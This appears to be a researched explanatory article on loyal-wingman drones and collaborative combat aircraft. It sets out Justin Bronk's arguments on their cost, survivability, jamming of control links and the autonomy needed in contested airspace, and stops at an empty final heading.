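# Justin Bronk on Loyal-Wingman Drones and Collaborative Combat Aircraft

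## Justin Bronk, the aircraft, and the case for building them

A loyal wingman is an uncrewed combat aircraft that flies with a crewed fighter and takes direction from it. The US Air Force calls its version a collaborative combat aircraft, or CCA, and other countries have adopted the name. Air forces want these aircraft because modern fighters are now so expensive that few countries own many, and a war against Russia or China could destroy them faster than factories could replace them. Justin Bronk, a British airpower analyst, agrees with most of that assessment. He doubts that loyal wingmen will soon let air forces add large numbers of aircraft cheaply, but he has urged Britain to build stealthy uncrewed aircraft that can fight without a live link to a human operator.

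Bronk is Senior Research Fellow for Airpower and Technology at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, and an associate professor at the Royal Norwegian Air Force Academy. His doctorate, from King's College London, was on the development of British combat aircraft. RUSI's profile page, *Justin Bronk*, lists Russian and Chinese ground-based air defences, uncrewed combat aircraft and the air war over Ukraine among his specialities. A good deal of his work concerns what Russian missile batteries can do to aircraft, and loyal wingmen would have to fly against those batteries.

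### What a loyal wingman does

These aircraft are about the size of a small crewed jet. The Strategist's *The big question over fighter-like drones* compares the first American CCAs to the Folland Gnat, a tiny British jet of the 1950s, and points out that they need runways, fuel, parking and maintenance.

The simplest job for a loyal wingman is carrying extra missiles. Anything hanging under a stealth fighter's wings shows up on radar, so an aircraft such as the F-35 keeps its weapons in internal bays, which hold only a few missiles.

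An uncrewed aircraft could also fly ahead and search with its radar, taking on the risk of being detected, while the crewed fighter behind it keeps its own radar off. A radar pulse weakens with the square of the distance it travels, and the echo has to travel back as well, so the echo's strength falls with the fourth power of the distance to the target. An enemy with a good warning receiver can therefore usually detect a radar from much farther away than the radar can detect the enemy. Bronk (2018) used this in *Next Generation Combat Aircraft* to explain why Russian Flanker fighters reveal their presence when they search for Western ones (the newest Western radars are much harder to detect).

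A jammer that flies close to its target also needs far less power than one a hundred miles back. Jamming is part of electronic warfare, which also includes deceiving or listening to an enemy's radars and radio links and protecting one's own. Finally, a wingman can act as a decoy. If it looks enough like a fighter on radar, the defenders may waste a missile on it and reveal their position.

The MQ-9 Reaper, the best-known armed drone, does none of this. Its crew fly it from the ground and need a radio link to it the whole time. It suits long patrols over places with weak air defences, but would fare badly in contested airspace, meaning airspace that an enemy defends with modern missiles, fighters and jamming. A loyal wingman would do most of its own flying. A human would give it a task, its software would work out how to do it, and the human would watch and step in when necessary.

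A wingman is supposed to come home and fly again, unlike a cruise missile or a one-way attack drone, which also flies itself but is destroyed when it hits its target. Mark Gunzinger and Lukas Autenried drew this distinction in *Understanding the Promise of Skyborg and Low-Cost Attritable Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2020), an early argument for these aircraft published by the Mitchell Institute, an American airpower think tank. Skyborg was a US Air Force project to write shared software for a family of cheap uncrewed aircraft. Their key word, "attritable", means reusable but cheap enough that a commander can accept losing some in combat. This distinction matters less if a wingman will probably survive only a handful of sorties, because a buyer may then reasonably ask what the ability to return is worth and whether a missile would have done.

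The remaining related term is uncrewed combat aerial vehicle, or UCAV. Broadly, it covers any uncrewed aircraft built to fight, including loyal wingmen, but Bronk usually uses it more narrowly. In 2018 he described an aircraft that finds, ranks and attacks targets according to objectives that humans set before or during the flight. Humans would supervise it where possible but would not steer it. Such an aircraft could work with a fighter but would not depend on one. The difference between UCAVs in this sense and loyal wingmen is one of degree. An article from NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC) places both on a single spectrum, from the wingman that works closely with one fighter to the aircraft that receives only occasional human input.

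### The programmes and the British tiers

Boeing Australia developed the MQ-28A Ghost Bat for the Royal Australian Air Force, which at first called the project "Loyal Wingman" (European Security & Defence, *CCAs, RCS, Loyal Wingmen and Effectors*, 2025). The US Air Force aims to field thousands of CCAs and in April 2024 chose Anduril and General Atomics to build the first test aircraft, according to *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). By November 2026 American CCAs had flown in formation and practised long-range air combat for the first time (Stassis, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, 2026).

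Britain uses a wider term, autonomous collaborative platform (ACP), for uncrewed aircraft that show some autonomy and work with other aircraft. The Royal Air Force's *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy*, which appeared in 2024, sorts them by how much the loss of one would hurt:

- Tier 1, disposable: an aircraft with a life of one mission or very few.
- Tier 2, attritable: the operators expect it to survive the mission, but can accept losses.
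- Tier 3, survivable: an aircraft of such value that losing it would significantly affect how the RAF fights.

The strategy's glossary marks "loyal wingman" as outdated and puts such aircraft in Tier 2 or Tier 3. It also excludes cruise missiles from "uncrewed systems", so the scheme leaves out the most obvious competitor to Tier 1. The tiers are based partly on cost, so a Tier 2 aircraft whose price keeps rising will move towards Tier 3, and commanders will hesitate to risk it, even if its mission has not changed.

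### The case for affordable mass

Supporters begin with the state of the fighter fleets. In September 2021 General Mark Kelly, then head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, warned that the existing fleet would fail in plausible wars with China over Taiwan. CSIS explains why. By 2022 the fleet had shrunk to less than half its 1990 size, and the average fighter was about 30 years old. A new F-35 arrives two to three years after the Air Force pays for it, and the supply chain is sized for roughly 150 a year. Underlying these problems is the rising unit cost of each new generation of fighter, which has increased on average more than tenfold every 20 years since the Wright brothers.

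Europe is worse off. In 2018 Bronk put the largest European air forces at fewer than 300 fast jets each, with between a fifth and a half of any fleet available at a given time. Such an air force could therefore put up about 150 aircraft at best and a few dozen at worst. Bronk had no access to the classified estimates of how long these forces would last in intense fighting against Russia, but few of the planners and aircrew he talked to seriously questioned a working assumption of two to four weeks.

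The missing quantity is combat mass, supporters' term for the useful fighting power a force can bring to bear. People often loosely equate it with the number of aircraft. JAPCC's *Autonomous Collaborative Platforms* (2026), which carries a disclaimer that it does not represent NATO policy, lists three shortfalls in the alliance's air forces. They have too few aircraft and munitions to overwhelm an advanced defence. Their older aircraft would not survive long inside one. So much of their strength is concentrated in a few valuable crewed aircraft that commanders will be slow to commit them.

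More of the existing fighters would help with numbers, but supporters think the single fighter that does everything has reached its limits. Bronk (2021), in *Combat Air Power 2021*, reported on a conference with speakers from Britain, the United States, France, Germany, Italy and Sweden. Although they were working on rival programmes, they all said that no one could build a single fighter with enough survivability and firepower at a sustainable price. They all proposed dividing the equipment among several aircraft. One would carry the radar, another the jammer and others the missiles, and a crewed fighter would probably direct them.

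This should make the force harder to beat in two ways. Shooting down one aircraft removes only one function, or part of one, rather than everything a fighter carries. The defender also has more targets to shoot at. An integrated air defence system, which links radars, missiles, fighters and command posts to defend an area, is formidable against a few intruders, but its launchers hold a limited number of missiles. A crewed force can respond by staying back and using stand-off weapons, the missiles and glide bombs that aircraft release from outside most of the defences, but this is difficult against moving targets. Bronk pointed out in 2018 that such missiles still need fresh, precise data to hit a mobile launcher, and that a fighter like the French Rafale cannot gather that data with its own sensors from a safe distance. Collecting it therefore requires sending a person or a sensor closer.

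JAPCC illustrates the idea with an imagined Russian offensive against the Baltic states. Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, is heavily defended against air attack, and many crewed aircraft would be lost if they went in alone. Instead, several kinds of ACP accompany the fighters, some to sense, some to jam and some to strike. Many ACPs are lost at first, but the defences weaken, and the crewed aircraft survive to exploit the gap. This mission, the suppression or destruction of enemy air defences (SEAD or DEAD), is probably the most attractive use for uncrewed aircraft. But the scenario is weak evidence for them because it assumes what their critics dispute, above all that ACPs would arrive in quantity and keep working together under attack.

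The argument about risk is stronger, because part of it holds whatever the aircraft costs. When an uncrewed aircraft is lost, no pilot is killed or captured, and no one has to mount a rescue. Pilots are also slow to replace. Bronk's 2018 study warned that in a major war the front line would need the instructors who train new aircrew, so even if more fighters suddenly became available, there might be nobody ready to fly them. The Royal Air Force adds that it keeps improving its crewed aircraft to help them survive, but each improvement makes them more expensive and slower to acquire, which makes commanders less willing to risk them. An aircraft that the service can afford to lose offers a way out of this cycle, though commanders' willingness to lose it still depends on its cost.

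The last argument for these aircraft is that they could be built faster. A crewed fighter's structure, engine and electronics must last for decades. Gunzinger and Autenried expected attritable aircraft to last a few years, or perhaps only months, which allows less expensive components. They thought production might take weeks, compared with 18 months or more for an advanced fighter. They made this forecast when the US Air Force had only prototypes to judge from.

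Updates should come faster too. According to CSIS, the CCA programme buys its software separately from its airframes, under government-owned standards. Engineers can then add or replace modules without touching the code that keeps the aircraft flying safely or repeating the whole certification. In an early sign that this can work, Shield AI fitted its Hivemind software to another firm's target drone in 180 days.

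Supporters sometimes credit one aircraft with the advantages of several. JAPCC lists runway independence as an advantage of ACPs, since aircraft that can launch from dispersed sites are harder to destroy on the ground. The Mitchell Institute made the same point in 2020, but noted that the prototypes that didn't need runways carried modest payloads. It therefore suggested that such aircraft might be most valuable for jamming and sensing, and presented them as a complement to stealth fighters. The Gnat-sized American CCAs carry more but need an airfield, so an air force choosing between the two types has to give up either payload or runway independence.

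The ambition has grown nonetheless. At the 2021 conference Air Marshal Andrew Turner, then the RAF's deputy commander for capability, spoke of a combat force that might be 80 per cent uncrewed by 2040. *Bridging Crewed and Uncrewed*, by Bronk's RUSI colleague Christoph Bergs, observed that in 2026 Britain joined the small group of countries that have budgeted for a CCA. The British concept is called Storm Fighter, and an RAF official quoted in Inside Unmanned Systems' *BAE Bets on Sovereignty, Unveils Brontanax Loyal Wingman to British Military* wanted wingmen that were "good enough, cheap enough, that can be produced fast enough". The quotation sums up the supporters' case, but all three requirements are open to argument.

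### Where Bronk agrees, and where he parts from them

Bronk himself made much of this case in 2018, when he argued that the next generation of combat aircraft had to shift most losses from scarce crewed aircraft to expendable ones. He proposed pairing a fairly modest new fighter with small, regularly updated batches of UCAVs. In 2020 he suggested turning Tempest, Britain's planned next fighter, into an uncrewed system, a proposal that RUSI's *Can The UK Afford To Develop Its Tempest Optionally-Manned Stealth Fighter?* (2020) summarises. He returned to the idea in 2023, after Tempest had become part of the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) with Japan and Italy. In RUSI's *The Global Combat Air Programme is Writing Cheques that Defence Can’t Cash*, he urged Britain to build a small fleet of stealthy UCAVs for reconnaissance and attacks on air defences if it could not properly fund the fighter.

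Bronk disputes whether useful loyal wingmen can be cheap enough to buy in large numbers and lose. His chapter in Bronk and Watling's *Necessary Heresies* (2021) is titled "Swarming Munitions, UAVs and the Myth of Cheap Mass". He also disputes how much such an aircraft must be able to do alone, because he thinks Russian jamming can break the control link to even a very stealthy one. His third dispute is over what to buy first. In the 2023 commentary he complained that the RAF had inadequate stocks of weapons for attacking air defences, though he was criticising an underfunded fighter and did not discuss wingmen.

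## Whether these aircraft are cheap enough to lose

Bronk's argument in his 2021 chapter is narrower than its title, which calls cheap mass a myth. In the book's introduction, he and Jack Watling, a land warfare specialist at RUSI, accept that several countries are rapidly developing swarming munitions and attritable drones, and that these will change air tactics considerably. But they think enthusiasts greatly overstate the savings, and that air forces probably won't be able to afford as many of these weapons as they imagine. Air forces therefore shouldn't count on them to replace fighters on a large scale, and may have to be selective about targets.

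According to RUSI's *Recording*, the page for the book's launch, no munition will be hypersonic, smart and cheap enough to buy in bulk all at once. A wingman is a different kind of machine, but its designers face the same conflict between performance and price.

### Why capability costs money

Bronk told a House of Lords committee in October 2025 that maximum take-off weight is one of the best predictors of what an aircraft costs to buy and fly, and that stealth and supersonic speed raise the cost at any given weight (International Relations and Defence Committee, *The UK's future relationship with the US*, 2025). He was discussing the F-47, a new American crewed fighter. It has to reach targets about 1,000 nautical miles away and return, compared with 550 to 600 for an F-35, and because it is stealthy it must carry all its fuel and weapons inside, so it will be huge. Bronk guessed that it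 would cost $310–350 million per aircraft and about $200,000 per flying hour.

Almost none of this depends on there being a pilot. A wingman that has to fly as far as a fighter needs enough fuel, and carrying that fuel takes a bigger airframe with a more powerful engine, which burns more fuel. Weapons have a similar effect. The MQ-28 is 11.7 metres long and can fly about 2,000 nautical miles, but the versions that European Security & Defence described in 2025 had no internal weapons bay, so a missile had to hang underneath, where radar can detect it. Boeing will probably fix this with a later version that has a bay and larger wings.

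In 2024 the US Air Force thought it could buy CCAs for as little as $1,200 per pound, about a third of the rate for crewed fighters, but only if sensors and other mission equipment also came down in price (Tirpak (2024), *CCA Drones Could Cost Less Than $1,200 per Pound*). At that rate $25 million would buy almost 21,000 pounds of aircraft, which is more than an empty F-16 weighs, and the first American CCAs are closer in size to a Gnat. Either they will cost far less than $25 million, or their mission equipment will cost more than the airframe.

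Designers can also save money by accepting lower performance. The MQ-28 manoeuvres at up to 4g, less than half of what a modern fighter can pull. General Atomics based its CCA on an experimental aircraft that favoured endurance over speed and agility, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)*. An uncrewed aircraft has no cockpit or ejection seat, and Bergs (2026), in *Luftwaffe CCAs*, adds that prices may fall if factories build in volume and regulators certify engines for shorter lives. A wingman can therefore be much cheaper than a fighter, as long as its owner doesn't keep giving it more of a fighter's work. The American congressman Rob Wittman, who supports CCAs, said he had no reservations about their affordability but warned against "requirement creep" that would make a basic aircraft more expensive (Breaking Defense's *Wittman*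 (2024)).

Survivability is the hardest requirement to give up. Bergs doubts that fairly cheap CCAs could get through Russian air defences in large enough numbers, with powerful enough weapons, to destroy important targets. An aircraft built to survive the trip needs stealth and countermeasures, and its price then starts to approach that of a crewed fighter. The journalist Mark Urban makes the same argument about the Reaper and its successor. He writes in *The Drone Trap* that adding stealth, in-flight refuelling and agility starts to close the gap between a £30 million drone and a £100 million F-35. Neither shows how steeply the price climbs. The argument is also weaker for a wingman that carries spare missiles some way behind the front than for one that has to fly over the missile batteries.

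### What the aircraft cost now

Bronk doesn't seem to have publicly estimated the price of either the MQ-28 or the American CCAs. Bergs gives current estimates of $10–15 million for the MQ-28 and $20–30 million for Increment 1, the first American batch. There seems to be no official MQ-28 price to check Bergs's figure against, and it is unclear whether $15 million would cover a version with a weapons bay.

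The US Air Force has disclosed little about what a CCA will cost. Frank Kendall, Secretary of the Air Force when the programme began, hoped a CCA would cost about a third as much as an F-35, or roughly $30 million at most, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*. In March 2026 Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, said the cost was below $30 million. But when the Air Force awarded production contracts that June, Helfrich declined to say how many aircraft it was buying or what each would cost (Defense One's *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (2026)).

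The budget doesn't show whether CCAs are cheap enough to lose, because the Air Force requested $996.5 million to buy them for 2027 without giving a quantity. Air & Space Forces Magazine calculated that this would pay for around 40 aircraft if the price fell below $25 million. Analysts cited in Military Times' *From prototypes to production* (2026) expected about 30, which works out at about $33 million each. The request is therefore consistent with the programme either comfortably beating its price target or missing it. Part of the money also goes on spare parts, so dividing the whole request by the number of aircraft overstates the price of each.

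None of these prices includes development. The Air Force has spent about $1.91 billion on developing CCAs since fiscal 2024 and asked for another $1.37 billion for 2027. Spread over only the 150 aircraft it has promised by the end of the decade, this money would add about $22 million to each, nearly doubling the price. *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the Air Force now wants at least 500 by 2032, which would reduce the added cost to less than $7 million each. Both figures are rough because some of the money is for later versions. A country that develops its own wingman and buys a few dozen will have a development cost per aircraft much closer to the higher figure.

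Kratos's Valkyrie, an American competitor, is cheaper, at $6–8 million (Trevithick (2026), in *MQ-58 Valkyrie Drones Now Cost $6M-$8M Each*). The US Air Force may also be moving towards cheaper aircraft. Its wargames favour larger numbers of cheaper CCAs for a war in the Pacific, and General Joseph Kunkel, then its head of force design, said that at least some of the next batch would very likely cost less, to "provide mass" (TWZ's *Air Force’s Next Batch Of Collaborative Combat Drones Could Be Less ‘Exquisite’*). This complicates the arguments on both sides, because it suggests that Increment 1 is too expensive to supply the numbers needed on its own, as Bronk would expect, but also that a buyer who accepts a less capable aircraft can get one for the price of a small business jet.

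### What one-way drones can and can't tell us

In *Order Missiles and Bombs to Increase European Combat Air Mass, Not Drones* (RUSI, 2026), Bronk gives his most detailed recent cost figures, which are for one-way attack drones, a simpler weapon than collaborative combat aircraft. Russia and Ukraine typically launch 250 to 500 of these drones at each other a night. The simplest cost about $25,000, but one with a jet engine, or with electronic warfare or communications equipment, can cost well over $150,000. Bronk puts a wave of 500 at more than $35 million, an average of about $70,000 each, and says the same money would buy a salvo of advanced cruise missiles with better warheads and a better chance of reaching their targets.

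Defenders shoot down the vast majority of the drones, and few of the rest do critical damage. Launching them also takes thousands of people to move them to launch sites, program their routes, protect the sites and keep everything supplied. Bronk expects a NATO version to cost considerably more, because of Western wages and procurement rules and because NATO would have to build the whole organisation from scratch.

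The cost of each drone that reaches its target depends heavily on the share that get through. The Strategist's *Not just drones, but massed swarms of them. Defences can’t cope* reports that roughly 20 per cent of Russian drones have penetrated Ukraine's defences at times. That is consistent with Bronk's "vast majority", and would mean 100 arrivals from his wave of 500, at $350,000 per arrival. If only 5 per cent got through, each arrival would cost $1.4 million. Paying $350,000 looks like quite a good deal for Russia, at least against fragile targets such as oil depots, but $1.4 million is hard to justify for such a small warhead.

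Davis (2025) makes a serious case for the other side in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*. He argues that cheap drones do create a "mass effect", and expects production to accelerate. He draws partly on Lanchester's laws, a set of equations for attrition in battle. In the best-known version, a force's strength equals the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of their number, so an army with three times as many units can match its enemy even if each unit is only a ninth as good. This assumes that every unit can fire at the enemy, but a good air defence can keep some of them from doing so.

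All of this applies only indirectly to wingmen, because a one-way drone costs its full price every time it flies. The average cost per sortie of a reusable aircraft is its price multiplied by the chance of losing it, plus fuel, maintenance and whatever it fires. If the enemy shoots down a $25 million wingman on one sortie in twenty, the average loss is $1.25 million per sortie. At one in five, it is $5 million, and a buyer would start considering missiles instead. Bergs points out that long-range precision missiles already cost less per unit than CCAs.

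Kendall's target implies a price of about $90 million for an F-35, so an air force can lose between three and four wingmen at $25 million each for the price of one F-35. That's an advantage, but the air force still couldn't afford a tactic that loses ten times as many aircraft. It would also run out of wingmen. If one in ten is lost on each sortie, fewer than half are left after seven sorties, however little each one cost.

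This may be why the vocabulary has become so careful. The US Air Force calls its CCAs attritable but not expendable, and accepts putting them at risk only when the benefit justifies it. Mark Gunzinger, who helped argue for "attritable" aircraft in 2020, later said that he and his colleagues had avoided the word in a newer study because a commander's willingness to lose an aircraft depends so much on the situation (The Strategist). That seems right, because a commander who has 500 wingmen and urgently needs to win will risk aircraft that a commander with only 24 would keep on the ground.

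### Where Bronk thinks uncrewed fleets save money

Bronk is more optimistic than many supporters about the benefits of not having to train pilots. In his 2023 RUSI commentary on GCAP, he wrote that a country has to buy three or four fast jets for every one that it can keep ready over the long term, because some jets are used to teach pilots to fly the type and the front-line squadrons take turns to train, deploy and rest. Most flying hours go on keeping aircrew in practice. Software doesn't need this practice, so an air force could in theory keep almost every uncrewed aircraft at the front and fly it a fraction as often. Engineers could also change the design between batches without retraining pilots.

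Bronk was describing the stealthy UCAV he proposed as a fallback in case Britain could not properly fund the GCAP fighter. Unlike a wingman, that aircraft would not need a fighter beside it. Pilots who direct wingmen have to practise. A speaker at a 2023 panel said that crews would come to trust CCAs by working with them every day and seeing them respond the same way every time (Air & Space Forces Association's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Vectors* (2023)). Bronk had noticed a related problem in 2021, that automated aircraft, like driverless cars, are easier to make safe around each other than around humans.

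How much this reduces the saving depends on how many wingmen the training units need. The table is for a hypothetical air force that wants 24 aircraft ready to fight, with an F-35 priced at $90 million and a wingman at $25 million. It excludes the few extra aircraft that any fleet needs to cover maintenance.

| Force with 24 aircraft ready | Aircraft to buy | Purchase cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F-35s | 72–96 | $6.5–8.6 billion |
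| Uncrewed aircraft as expensive as an F-35, all at the front | 24 | $2.2 billion |
| Wingmen, all at the front | 24 | $0.6 billion |
| Wingmen, with training and resting units at a quarter of the wartime allotment | 36–42 | $0.9–1.05 billion |
| Wingmen, with those units at the full wartime allotment | 72–96 | $1.8–2.4 billion |

If every squadron needs its full set of wingmen all the time, the only saving is the lower unit price. If a quarter of the set is enough, most of the saving from a smaller fleet remains. Simulators should reduce the number of aircraft needed. At the time of the 2021 conference that Bronk reported on, the RAF planned to do most of its training for Tempest and the F-35 in simulators, and a wingman ought to be easier to simulate than a human colleague because the simulator can run the wingman's own software. Real flights will still be necessary to check that the aircraft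 behaves as the software does on the ground.

Savings on total staff are less certain than savings on pilots. According to a guest commentary for RUSI, each drone of an older type needs up to 150–200 people, including maintenance staff, remote pilots and targeting crews. A wingman that mostly flies itself needs fewer staff, but people still have to repair, refuel and arm it.

The table's second row weakens part of Bronk's case. Even if an uncrewed aircraft cost as much as an F-35, an air force could have 24 ready aircraft for between a quarter and a third of the purchase cost of a crewed fleet, and it would save on training flights every year. So an expensive UCAV can be good value, even if it is much too expensive to throw away. But a fleet with no training aircraft also has no reserve. If an air force that bought exactly 24 UCAVs lost ten, it would have 14 left, whereas a crewed air force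 could replace ten lost jets from its training units, though the lost training would hurt it later.

### Cost per effect

Supporters argue, more fundamentally, that the price of an aircraft is the wrong measure. At the 2021 conference, Gunzinger urged planners to compare the cost of each effect on the battlefield instead of the number of aircraft. The cost of destroying a missile battery, for example, should include every aircraft that takes part, the weapons they use and the losses they suffer.

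An invented example shows why this can favour wingmen. Eight F-35s, which cost $90 million each, attack a defended target, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being shot down. The average loss is $36 million per mission. If eight $25 million wingmen fly ahead and draw most of the fire, the risk to each fighter might drop to 1 per cent, while each wingman has a 10 per cent chance of being shot down. The average loss falls to $27 million and far fewer pilots are shot down, although the air force loses about twice as many aircraft. But if the risk to each wingman rises to 15 per cent, the average loss is $37 million, slightly more than without wingmen. The result depends almost entirely on loss rates, and nobody has sent wingmen against a modern air defence system often enough to know them.

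Bronk could hardly object to the method, since he uses it himself to compare a wave of drones with a salvo of cruise missiles. But it creates a difficulty for supporters, because the aircraft must then compete with every other way of doing the job. The Strategist gives the example of the AR3, a small, catapult-launched propeller drone that carries a jammer. A group of them could arrive near an enemy radar just before the main attack. Even if the defenders shot down every one, the mission would succeed if the strike aircraft got through, so the ability to return matters little for that job.

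Bergs proposes a more modest role for CCAs than replacing fighters or missiles. An air force would use them to fill specific gaps, such as jamming from inside the defended area or gathering intelligence where a crewed aircraft would be at too much risk. A few aircraft might be enough for this, and $20 million each might be a bargain. But a few aircraft would not give Europe the large, cheap fleet that supporters have promised.

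## How much autonomy contested airspace requires

Jamming is Bronk's main reason for wanting an aircraft that can fight autonomously. In his 2023 commentary for RUSI, he wrote that Russian forces can detect the control link of even a very stealthy remotely piloted aircraft, then jam it or take it over, so an aircraft that depends on the link fails. He concluded that a UCAV must be able to do its main tasks, including killing, without real-time human control. He added that operators don't need to use this autonomy short of war.

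The argument works well against the Reaper, the kind of aircraft Bronk was comparing his UCAV with. It applies less clearly to a loyal wingman, because the person directing the wingman may be only a few miles away and doesn't steer it.

### Whether an enemy can cut the link

A stealthy shape reflects little radar energy back to the enemy, but the aircraft still has to receive orders by radio and transmit what it sees. An enemy can jam the receiver and detect the transmissions.

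Jamming drowns a receiver in noise, so the important question is whether the jammer or the friendly transmitter is stronger at the aircraft's antenna. Both signals weaken with the square of the distance they travel:

jamming ÷ signal = (jammer power ÷ transmitter power) × (distance to transmitter ÷ distance to jammer)²

The wingman designers' best reply to Bronk is that a link from a nearby pilot is harder to jam than one from a distant ground station. Suppose that a jammer is 60 miles from the drone and has the same power as the friendly radio. The jamming would be nine times stronger than the signal from a ground station 180 miles away, but the signal from a fighter 12 miles away would be 25 times stronger than the jamming. Christian Enemark accepts this advantage in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, although he has serious ethical doubts about these aircraft.

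But the advantage disappears if the wingman flies ahead. With the jammer 12 miles away and the fighter 60 miles behind, the jamming is 25 times stronger than the fighter's signal. The link is therefore fairly safe for a wingman that stays close to the fighter to carry spare missiles, but not for one that goes forward to find missile batteries.

Better radios can recover some of this. *Mass Precision Strike*, Bronk and Watling's study of drones for armies, describes radios that hop rapidly between frequencies, antennas that accept commands from only one direction, and drones that relay orders to each other. In the example above, an antenna 100 times less sensitive towards the jammer than towards the fighter would again make the signal four times stronger than the jamming, but a jammer with 100 times the power would cancel that out.

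Bronk and Watling also found that these advantages don't last. In mid-2023, a new control or navigation system for Ukrainian drones worked best for about two weeks, then got steadily worse for another four. Within six to twelve weeks, the Russians had usually learned enough about its signals to jam or deceive it along the whole front. Most of these drones were much cheaper than a wingman, and NATO could keep its best signals secret until a war began. Still, a link that works at the start of a war may not work a month later unless engineers keep changing it.

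A short link is also harder to detect. A fighter 12 miles from its wingman needs less than 1/200 of the power that the ground station would need from 180 miles away, and it can transmit in a narrow beam. At the 2021 conference that Bronk reported on, British, Italian and French speakers all thought such hard-to-intercept links were essential. Air Marshal Turner said the RAF should not field anything that couldn't connect to the network. Philippe Gros, of the Foundation for Strategic Research in Paris, agreed that the links were necessary but thought the uncrewed aircraft must also be able to finish their missions without them.

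Gros's position seems the most sensible. Bronk is right that nobody should count on the link, but his commentary doesn't discuss a short, directional link, which Russian jammers probably couldn't block everywhere and all the time. Taking over an aircraft is harder than jamming its link, because the enemy has to forge an order that the aircraft's software will accept as genuine.

### What an aircraft can do without the link

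A wingman's software flies the aircraft, so the pilot only has to get an occasional order through. Bronk and Watling similarly note that satellite links are hard to jam but slow, so an operator can use one to change a drone's orders but would struggle to steer it. A satellite antenna needs a fairly large airframe, which a wingman has.

If not even occasional orders can reach a drone, how much it can still do depends on its job. A decoy or a jamming aircraft can carry on. A wingman sent to bomb a bridge could finish the attack as a cruise missile would, because a human chose the bridge before take-off. One that carries missiles for a fighter pilot to use might have to return without firing them.

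Mobile missile launchers are the hard case because nobody knows exactly where they will be when the aircraft takes off. If the link is down, software has to identify them and decide whether to fire. Bronk wants UCAVs mainly to attack air defences and gather intelligence behind them, so his conclusion follows for those aircraft, but not for all wingmen. An air force could still get a lot of use out of wingmen that jam and search but are forbidden to fire without permission.

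A partly working link doesn't solve the problem either. Bronk and Watling point out that jamming affects the receiver, so many drones can still send data when they can no longer receive it. A pilot could watch a wingman line up on the wrong target and be unable to stop it. The designers have to choose in advance what the aircraft does when it receives no commands. If it holds fire, the enemy can disarm it with a jammer, but if it is allowed to fire, the pilot will be least able to veto a strike where the fighting is heaviest.

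An aircraft with permission to fire still has to find its way and recognise the target. Satellite navigation signals are weak and easy to jam. The usual backup, inertial navigation, works out a position from the aircraft's own movements, but its errors grow with time. A camera can match the ground to a stored map, though not through low cloud or over featureless snow. Bronk and Watling think these methods can often get a weapon to the right area but can't guide it precisely onto the target. A seeker that homes in on radar emissions can provide that precision against a radar, as long as the radar is on. If the crew switch it off, the aircraft may have to recognise it from images, and decoys and camouflage can fool that recognition.

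A wingman can carry better sensors than the small drones in that study, but they raise its price. The easiest target for an autonomous aircraft is therefore a transmitting radar, while a silent launcher under a net is much harder.

As early as 2018, Bronk was fairly confident that UCAVs could fight effectively in a major war without anything like general human intelligence. He thought automation couldn't yet replace a pilot's judgement in politically sensitive missions. Software has improved greatly since then, which supports the first view and may eventually weaken the second.

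### Mixing people and machines

Bronk's 2021 comparison with driverless cars gives another reason to doubt the wingman idea. Driverless cars mix more easily with each other than with human drivers, because software can transmit its exact planned movements to other software. A fighter pilot who suddenly breaks left to avoid a missile gives the wingman no warning.

The remark is only a footnote in his chapter on cheap mass. The analogy is imperfect because aircraft, unlike cars on a narrow road, can stay miles apart and at different heights. The problem is worst in close formation and much smaller for a wingman searching far ahead of the fighter, but that is also where the link is most vulnerable. Moving the wingman forward to keep it out of the pilot's way therefore means it needs more autonomy.

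Bronk's alternative only partly avoids the problem. He expected his UCAVs to work with Typhoons and F-35s, and in a crowded air war they would have to keep clear of other crewed aircraft too. But they would need less moment-to-moment coordination than a wingman, and no pilot would have to direct them while flying a fighter.

### The aircraft Bronk proposed instead

Bronk has suggested two versions of this alternative. In RUSI's *Combat Air Choices for the UK Government*, a 2020 paper giving policymakers options before a defence review, he proposed making Tempest itself a UCAV. He estimated that finishing an optionally crewed Tempest would cost at least £25 billion, according to the summary RUSI featured. Leaving out the pilot would simplify the airframe and allow a smaller fleet. He conceded that British industry would make less profit because the air force would buy fewer aircraft.

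By 2023 the proposal had shrunk to a small fleet of stealthy UCAVs, meant as a fallback in case Britain couldn't properly fund a fighter. They could carry sensors, jammers or missiles. Bronk thought they would make Britain a valuable partner in any NATO air campaign, since the alliance is short of aircraft that can attack air defences or gather intelligence behind them. They might also sell well abroad, because few other countries offer anything similar.

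Bronk cites four precedents to show that the technology exists. The oldest is the X-45, an uncrewed jet that Boeing built for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He says that in trials as early as 2005 it showed a high degree of autonomy, including in finding targets and using weapons. Its successor in his account, Northrop Grumman's X-47B, had operated from aircraft carriers and refuelled itself in the air by 2015.

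The American services nevertheless cancelled their plans for front-line UCAVs or replaced them with unarmed aircraft. In 2018 Bronk suggested that the services either feared UCAVs would take money from crewed fighters or had built some in secret. It's also possible that they didn't trust the aircraft enough to depend on them in a war, which would make the X-45 a less encouraging precedent.

Bronk described China's GJ-11, a stealthy flying wing, as still under development in 2021 and as in service with the Chinese air force in 2023. Its adoption shows that a major air force thinks such an aircraft is worth having, but not how much it can do without its operators, which China is unlikely to publish.

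For Britain the most relevant precedent is Taranis, a stealthy demonstrator that BAE Systems began in 2006. Bronk suggested using the programme as a starting point. It cost £185 million in total, including more test flights than planned. That is remarkably low for a stealth aircraft, but Taranis was only a demonstrator, and its weapons bays were never tested. An operational UCAV would need working weapons, combat software, secure links and a production line. Britain and France had planned to combine technology from Taranis and the French nEUROn drone, but Drone Wars UK's *The future of British combat air power in the second drone age* (2020) reported that this was in doubt after Brexit and France's decision to start a separate project with Germany.

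### Who is responsible for what it hits

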